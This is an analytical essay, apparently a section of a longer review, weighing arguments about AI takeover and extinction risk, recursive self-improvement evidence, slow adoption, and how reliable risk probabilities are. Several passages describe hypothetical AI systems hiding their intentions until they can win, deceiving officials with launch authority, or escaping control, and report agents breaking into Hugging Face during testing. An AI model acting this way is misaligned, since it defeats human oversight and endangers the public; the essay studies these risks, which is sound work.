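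People who fear a takeover also point to speed. An AI system can break into a network overnight, before officials have met to discuss it. The argument is strong for computers but weaker for the physical world, where factories take years to build and even an engineered disease needs time to spread. A fast system might therefore seize control of machines and communications before anyone reacted, but killing everyone that quickly would be much harder.

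An AI system could make up for a lack of speed by hiding its intentions. It might behave well for years and act only once it expected to win, so nobody would see a reason to intervene early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which a simulated committee of senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials need this kind of practice, but a global cyberattack is an obvious sign that something is wrong, and a careful system would try to avoid giving one.

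Even people who saw the danger might be unable to switch the system off without hurting themselves. If hospitals, food deliveries and the electricity grid all ran on the same AI, a shutdown could kill thousands of people, so officials would hesitate. But as long as the AI needs people to repair power lines and make chips, it has a strong reason not to kill them. It has no such reason to leave them free, so its dependence on people protects them much better from extinction than from disempowerment.

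Robots would weaken that protection. RAND has warned separately that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI systems, but it thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if manufacturers applied them properly.

Competition may be the most ordinary reason for not stepping in. A company or country that shuts down a suspicious system bears all the losses, while its rivals share the benefit and carry on. Developers can evidently act on a warning, since OpenAI paused training in August 2026 after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though only for two weeks. Stopping for years on a suspicion would be much harder, particularly if the system was making them a lot of money.

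Defences that don't depend on catching the system early would help with several of these problems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure even against an attack by a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from AI attacks directed by terrorists, hostile states or power-hungry companies. Nobody has shown that it can work against an attacker much cleverer than the people who designed the defences.

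### Losing control without an attack

These scenarios assume an attack by somebody or something. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, criticises comparisons of AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear strike and considers the slower effects of nuclear winter a closer parallel. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* separates a decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have absorbed. For example, fraud and fake videos might destroy people's trust in official announcements, so that they ignore instructions during a pandemic a few years later.

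That kind of damage is plausible, but it's hard to see why it would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and European societies recovered. For accumulated damage to become existential, something must keep people from repairing it.

One possible answer is gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and co-authors' term for what Critch and Tsimerman describe as a slow loss of human control over the large systems we depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labor and military service. If machines provided nearly all of these, governments would have less reason to listen, and citizens could no longer put pressure on them by going on strike.

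Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system how to divide its budget between hospitals. In the first year, officials check every recommendation. The advice is good, so they check less each year, and after twenty years the ministry employs nobody who could do the work. The minister still signs the budget and can legally reject it, but she can't tell whether she should. If the same thing happened in every ministry, company and army, people could keep all their formal powers but be unable to use them, even though no AI system had seized anything or disobeyed anyone.

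Critch and Tsimerman's first scenario shows how this could end. Politicians begin by promising to follow the advice of AI systems, and some countries later give robots legal rights and let AI systems hold office. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of voters. Farmland earns more as a site for machines, food runs short, and people who protest have neither money nor votes. Machines quickly kill those who turn to violence, but nobody sets out to wipe out humanity, and most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy. Vermeer's claim that extinction couldn't happen by accident doesn't rule this out, because the scenario doesn't depend on the threats his team studied, which were nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating.

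The scenario requires people to be very passive. Voters would have to give robots the vote and not take it back as food prices rose. Farmers, armies and governments would all have to accept the loss of the food supply, although hunger has brought down many governments that had soldiers to defend them. A slow process would also give people decades to change their minds. The reply is that each step would benefit someone, and that a country that refused might fall behind its neighbours. Taken together, these arguments make a large loss of human influence fairly plausible, but mass starvation much less so, because people can live for a very long time under institutions they don't control, as most people in history have done.

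### If extinction is very hard

If Vermeer's team is right about the obstacles, anyone who predicts that AI will kill everyone must assume either that the AI has already taken control or that it would use a method nobody has yet described. But the team's results give no reason to expect fewer deaths in a disaster that falls short of extinction. The team rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because some people would survive, but it accepted that the war would be cataclysmic. It also took seriously the possibility that AI could help start one, by deceiving the people with launch authority or by gaining unauthorised control of the weapons.

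These obstacles count even less against permanent disempowerment. A system whose only goal was control wouldn't need to aim for extinction, and it could keep human workers to maintain it, so two of the team's four requirements wouldn't apply. But it would have to hold power indefinitely. Human dictatorships end when the ruler dies, the generals change sides or a neighbour invades. An AI system wouldn't grow old and might not need generals, but it could break down or lose to another AI system. Nobody has evidence about how long such rule would last, and the claim that it would be permanent is as poorly supported as the claim that everyone would die.

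The obstacles also affect which precautions are worth taking. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. He opposes shutting AI development down, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory considers this an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. Most of Vermeer's measures would save lives whether or not AI ever attacked anyone, but they mainly defend against weapons, and pandemic surveillance, for example, would not help the minister who can no longer tell whether to sign her budget.

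## How large is the leap from current technology?

An AI takeover would require systems far more capable than any that exist today, and many people dismiss the danger for that reason, but they may mean three different things. Some think today's systems lack the necessary abilities, which researchers can check by testing them. Others think the present way of building AI will never produce those abilities. Tests of current models can't settle that, because the answer depends on what drives progress and whether it will continue. Still others expect the abilities to arrive but to change the world slowly. The best evidence for that claim is how people have adopted earlier technologies and are adopting this one.

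### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Yann LeCun gave a mathematical reason to think that chatbots could never be reliable over long stretches of work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)^n

If a model got one token in a thousand wrong and couldn't correct its mistakes, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 90% of the time, but an answer of 10,000 tokens only about once in 22,000 attempts. Models turned out to be able to recover from their mistakes, however. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, worked for hours to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, and repaired its own tools along the way.

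In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their co-authors asked GPT-4 to plan tasks such as stacking blocks in a given order, and only about 12% of its plans worked. This was a sound measurement of GPT-4, but in 2024 some of the same researchers found that OpenAI's o1 solved nearly 98% of the standard block-stacking problems. It solved only about half of them when the researchers disguised the wording.

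Optimists have been wrong too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mistakes in both directions are a good reason to look at what systems can do now.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then worked out the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

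A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours and have answers a computer can check. It doesn't mean that the model can take over three days of someone's job. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and nobody caught the failures, the model would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

The most striking results have been in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about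 the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

These results make it very hard to maintain that AI can only repeat its training data. But mathematicians had chosen these problems and stated them precisely long before, Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer could check whether the proofs were right. Few important decisions in business or politics are defined so precisely or can be checked this way.

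The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues created it in 2025 from real freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had met it on 41.3%, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

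That is an enormous improvement in thirteen months, although Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects. Freelance clients also know roughly what they want, whereas much of an employee's work is finding out what needs doing. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

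Today's systems probably still lack the abilities needed for a takeover, but this is much less reassuring than it was in 2023. Sceptics could then point to systems that failed at simple plans, but current systems can prove famous theorems, even though they can't yet replace a research assistant.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores, works best when a computer can score each attempt immediately, as it can with a proof or a program. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

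METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Choosing what to study seems to be another weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers agree with one another about 77% of the time on these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. When Kapoor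 and colleagues had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The pattern is similar in AI companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running finished models.

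The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark extrapolations give time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics reply that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates, derived from a different index of AI ability. But a gap of that size would be hard to explain away entirely, and it suggests that a model can be very good at a well-defined problem and still be unreliable at the messy work around it.

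A takeover looks much more like messy work. An AI system would have to decide what to aim for, judge people's motives, cope with slow and misleading feedback, and probably succeed at the first attempt, since people would become far more careful after a failure. The ability to prove theorems is poor evidence of those skills. But some of the most dangerous abilities are easy to score automatically. A program can check whether a break-in worked, which may be one reason AI has improved so quickly at hacking. We also can't assume the gap will last, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

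### Can AI speed up its own development?

*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a 2024 essay by an AI researcher, accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could be an existential risk but argues that AI is unlikely to become that powerful "in the foreseeable future, with the current paradigms". One reader asked whether the foreseeable future meant three years or a thousand. The reader also pointed out that AI had changed a good deal in the previous six years, so there was little reason to expect its methods to stay the same for the next six.

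LeCun could be right that language models alone will never match human intelligence, but that would matter little if researchers soon found something better. They might find it much sooner with help from AI, which is why recursive self-improvement is so important to people who expect the leap to be short.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three steps. First, more capable AI does more and better research. Second, this extra work increases the total research effort, unless it is held up by a shortage of something else, such as computer chips for experiments. Third, the extra effort produces more capable AI, and the cycle begins again.

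The cycle can speed up or slow down. Suppose AI's capability doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, the total time can't exceed

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so capability would grow without limit within five years unless something stopped it. If each doubling takes 20% more time instead, the tenth alone takes more than five years. Something would certainly intervene in the first case, but perhaps not before AI had become far more capable than people. AI already helps with AI research, so the important issue is whether that help makes each improvement come sooner than the last.

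*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one ingredient, skill at choosing experiments. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

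Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The study also found that the quality of the models' final results, which matters at least as much as their speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method to make the work more like real research. The two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems were too few for a statistically significant result. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance before they trusted a small improvement, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

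None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Perhaps 40 hours on a single chip is too little for anyone to invent something. The test shows that AI can do the ordinary work of experimental research efficiently, but leaves open whether it can produce the rare new idea.

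Evidence from inside a company is more direct but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

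However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the most important part of the argument on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### From twice the progress to ten times the work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the things that improve models. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

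Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Suppose better software and more computing power had each supplied one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still supplies one, software has to supply three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software had instead supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

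Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of software progress = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises the estimate because the easiest discoveries are made first, and arrives at roughly tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

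The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nobody knows the right weights for the formula. If research work mattered more than computing power, a much smaller increase would be enough. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

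Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but she calls this extrapolation naive. OpenAI's public plans are slower. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it hoped to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, and people still chose the research priorities.

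### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating. One is that good ideas get harder to find. For decades chip makers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, but economists have found that this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, an AI system twice as good at research might make progress no faster, because the problems it faced would be twice as hard.

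Another reason is that progress needs several things at once, and if AI speeds up only some of them, the others hold everything back. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work in a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2 times faster

and even infinitely fast AI could only raise this to ten. The slow part might be waiting for an experiment to finish or for a factory to deliver more chips. Thorstad also thinks that an intelligence explosion is such an extraordinary claim that its supporters need very strong evidence for it.

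These objections are serious, but the first two don't show that acceleration must stop. Harder problems slow research down only if they get harder faster than the supply of research grows. A chip maker couldn't easily find 18 times as many engineers, but an AI company with enough chips can run more copies of its best model. And the 10% of a project that AI doesn't speed up will get faster too if AI learns to do that work.

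Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck. If research could go no faster than the supply of computing power allowed, extra work from AI would have made little difference, yet progress seems to have doubled. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could matter later, partly because some new methods may show their value only in very large training runs. He now considers an explosion more likely than he did, but it "could go either way". Even if the process never becomes self-sustaining, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

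Until recently, Thorstad and his opponents argued mostly from theory. The Anthropic assessment is the kind of evidence he asked for, but it covers one company over about a year, and most of what would make it convincing is secret. It is much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than that the speed-up will keep growing. Using AI to improve AI may also favour abilities that developers can easily measure. A system that gets better at finding improvements in programming and mathematics might become superb at mathematics over several cycles while its political judgement hardly changes.

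### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even if a company built a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, its effects would take decades to spread through the economy. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes three processes that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use a product, and many must do so before a technology changes a whole society.

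Different things limit how quickly AI methods are invented, turned into products and adopted. A laboratory might take only months to invent a better way to analyse medical scans. A company then has to build a product that works with hospitals' equipment and doesn't fail on unusual patients. Before using it, each hospital has to test it, pay for it, train its staff and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train radiologists, many of whom now use AI.

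Electricity followed a similar course. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it follows this pattern, not that it is unimportant.

The other half of their argument is about power, which they take to be the ability to change one's surroundings. Intelligence helps, but so do money, legal authority, machinery and other people's cooperation. People have never had to compete with technology unaided, and an AI system that tried to seize power would face governments and companies with powerful AI of their own. They therefore consider it misleading to compare such a system with a single unassisted human brain. They also think superintelligence, as usually described, is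 an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

They also made predictions that could prove wrong. One was that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people, perhaps working in teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters are some evidence against this, but people who gave an extra 21 pence to charity weren't acting seriously against their own interests.

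In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized the theory as a causal chain in which benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives society many chances to influence the outcome. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. For example, even if a system were excellent at designing drugs, it would still take time to see how patients in a trial responded to them.

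They note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast AI 2027, made remarkably accurate predictions in 2021 about AI technology but much less accurate ones about its social effects. Others expected AI to manipulate elections, and hardly anyone foresaw that long conversations with flattering chatbots would contribute to delusions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that we can't predict a technology's social effects from its abilities. But it is also a reason not to be very confident that those effects will be slow.

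In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, giving more weight to the technology. They want better ways to detect recursive self-improvement early, and they criticise people who treat bottlenecks as settling the question. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want to know whether parts of a trial could be done safely by computer or under better rules. They also object to treating today's institutions as fixed, since the pace of change depends partly on what those institutions decide.

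### Would slow adoption protect anyone?

An AI system can do harm before it is deployed. Agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them and before any regulator or hospital board could reject them. If a dangerous system escaped in the same way, the long process of turning it into a product would offer no protection.

AI companies are also among the fastest to adopt their own technology. A hospital may take years to approve a new model, but an AI company can give it to its researchers the day it is ready. Recursive self-improvement could therefore advance far inside a few companies before most of the economy changes much. People outside might see slow, ordinary progress and conclude that they have plenty of time.

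Attackers don't have to follow the rules that slow everyone else down. In Britain this autumn, criminals were using cheap AI models to exploit familiar weaknesses, while many organisations had yet to install available fixes. Their slowness to adopt the fixes made them more vulnerable. The same could happen with an AI system trying to gain power, if it moved faster than the institutions meant to contain it.

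AI might also spread faster than electricity did. A company doesn't have to rebuild its offices to use a system that understands plain instructions and can operate existing software, and the system can help install itself. But letting employees use a chatbot is much easier than letting AI run the payroll, and only the second kind of adoption changes who has power.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an escaped system would still need electricity, chips, money and people to maintain its hardware, and that governments could cut these off. This is a strong reply to the idea that a superintelligence would take over the world simply by being clever, but it is less convincing if the system hides for years while people willingly give it access to more and more of what it needs. Their account suggests that the economy is unlikely to transform suddenly, but it is much weaker evidence against a dangerous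 system doing great damage before the economy changes.

### How far can we extend the curve?

People share METR's chart so widely that it has attracted critics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that posts about it often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart can't support that prediction, but its central finding has held up well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could put them off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

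A doubling is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. This doesn't account for the recent growth, which came after the best models had already passed the easier range.

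In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of extra ability, the way one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" may describe the chosen measure as much as AI itself. We can still say that models now do tasks they used to fail, but not how much of the distance to superintelligence they have covered.

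Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions even over short periods. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is still equivalent to tenfold a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes making forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and finding them much too conservative by the following month.

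A steady trend also can't reveal a ceiling in advance. Suppose that horizons will eventually level off at 1,000 hours, along the S-shaped curve that often describes growth with a limit. At any moment, growth on this curve is the unlimited rate multiplied by

1 − (current horizon / 1,000)

At 27 hours, the growth rate with a ceiling is 97% of the rate without one, so horizons would double every 3.7 months instead of every 3.6. No existing test is precise enough to detect that difference, and the data fit both cases about equally well. Without a ceiling, the same trend leads to 270 hours by November 2027 and 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by November 2028.

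It is reasonable to expect models to do longer checkable tasks over the next year, because that trend has continued through several changes of method and surprised people who predicted it would end. The trend gives much less reason to expect AI to become equally good at open-ended work, and almost no reason to expect superintelligence by a particular date. But anyone who says "not yet" is describing only the latest models. Developers have replaced their leading models several times in the past year, and nobody has measured the next ones.

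## Are the probabilities more than guesses?

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of having an accident this year from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Evan Hubinger has no such records for his estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because nobody has observed other civilisations building superintelligence. Many sceptics therefore regard his estimate and others like it as guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they don't think governments should restrict AI development because of them.

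Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI. The forecaster can count similar past cases, deduce the number from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on her judgement.

### No past cases and no theory

To estimate a probability from past events, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of events she treats as comparable. Even for car accidents no single class is correct, since an insurer can group drivers by city, age or type of car, but the estimates won't differ much. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters for decades, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations.

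People have tried the same approach with AI, for example by using past animal extinctions. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given century is about 1 in 10,000. But none of those species died out because of a machine it had built, so the figure is almost no help in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these the main uncertainties.

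Even plentiful data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found a regular relationship between how deadly attacks are and how rare they are. Extending that relationship to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extrapolation has to go ten million times further. A count of deaths from AI so far would be an even worse guide to the risk from advanced AI, because it would cover only today's systems.

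Asteroids are the exception, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the regular relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. An asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

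The asteroid calculation works better than the terrorism one because asteroids obey the same physical laws whatever their size and don't respond to what people do. It still leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, which titotal thinks nobody can estimate reliably. Nearly all the uncertainty about AI is of this kind. Some researchers have tried to calculate when AI will match humans by assuming it will need about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control.

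The remaining basis for the estimates is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons that forecasters gave for their estimates in a 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might come up with. For instance, an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any better than a reader's.

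### Would a good track record help?

We often trust people who can't explain their judgement if they have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, because of how forecasters are scored, a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone tends to exaggerate rare dangers.

Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who says there is an 80% chance of rain gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Her logarithmic penalties are 0.22 and 1.61. If she had given rain a 0% chance and it had rained, her logarithmic penalty would have been infinite.

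Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, p. G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so she differs from F on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, G's expected extra Brier penalty is (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all questions, this comes to

∫ (0.01 − p)² dp, from p = 0 to 0.01 = 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.00000033

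The same calculation for the logarithmic rule gives about 0.01² / 4, or 0.000025.

F's advantage is so small that luck easily hides it. The variance of F's scores, which measures how widely luck scatters them, is about 0.039 under the Brier rule and 0.25 under the logarithmic rule. If F and G each answer N different questions, F has a 95% chance of getting the better average when

N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / advantage²

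This comes to about two billion questions under the logarithmic rule and two trillion under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor give a hundred million and a trillion. In a footnote, they round both variances to 0.1 and then keep only the powers of 0.01, so their logarithmic figure is about twenty times too low, and correcting it strengthens their point.

However, these figures all assume that F and G answer different questions. In a tournament everyone usually answers the same ones, so F and G would have identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. Roughly 1,000 of those would be about events with a true chance below 1%. G would expect ten of them to happen, but only about five would.

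That is still far more questions than any tournament has asked. But an organiser who suspected G of exaggerating could ask only about rare events, and would then need about a thousand questions. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

But the thousand rare events would have to be things like coups, bank failures and earthquakes, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections would not convince anyone that she was right. The lack of comparable events is therefore a much more serious problem for AI forecasts than the arithmetic of scoring.

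### The numbers and the questions behind them

The most elaborate attempt to get good estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers, and paid them partly for persuading one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

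The medians hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. A follow-up study found that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2% when they were asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to whatever numbers they have just seen. People rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life, so the percentage format may have pushed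 answers up as much as the "1 in X" format pushed them down.

In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the tournament's staff said the size of the effect was surprising but thought it was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters. That seems likely, since both groups had thought about the subject and were used to probabilities. The staff member also noted that researchers have done very little work on forecasts of low probabilities.

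Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but require less work from each one. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Because extinction was given only as an example, respondents had to decide which other outcomes were bad enough to count.

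Those 48% are about 350 people, or 8% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The true share would be 8% if everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, and 91% if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey is compatible with a wide range of shares between them. AI Impacts ran a larger version in 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

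*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy rather than a probability, since someone might want to slow down because of a 1% risk of extinction or because of unemployment.

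Newer expert panels mostly ask about events short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast enough to match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

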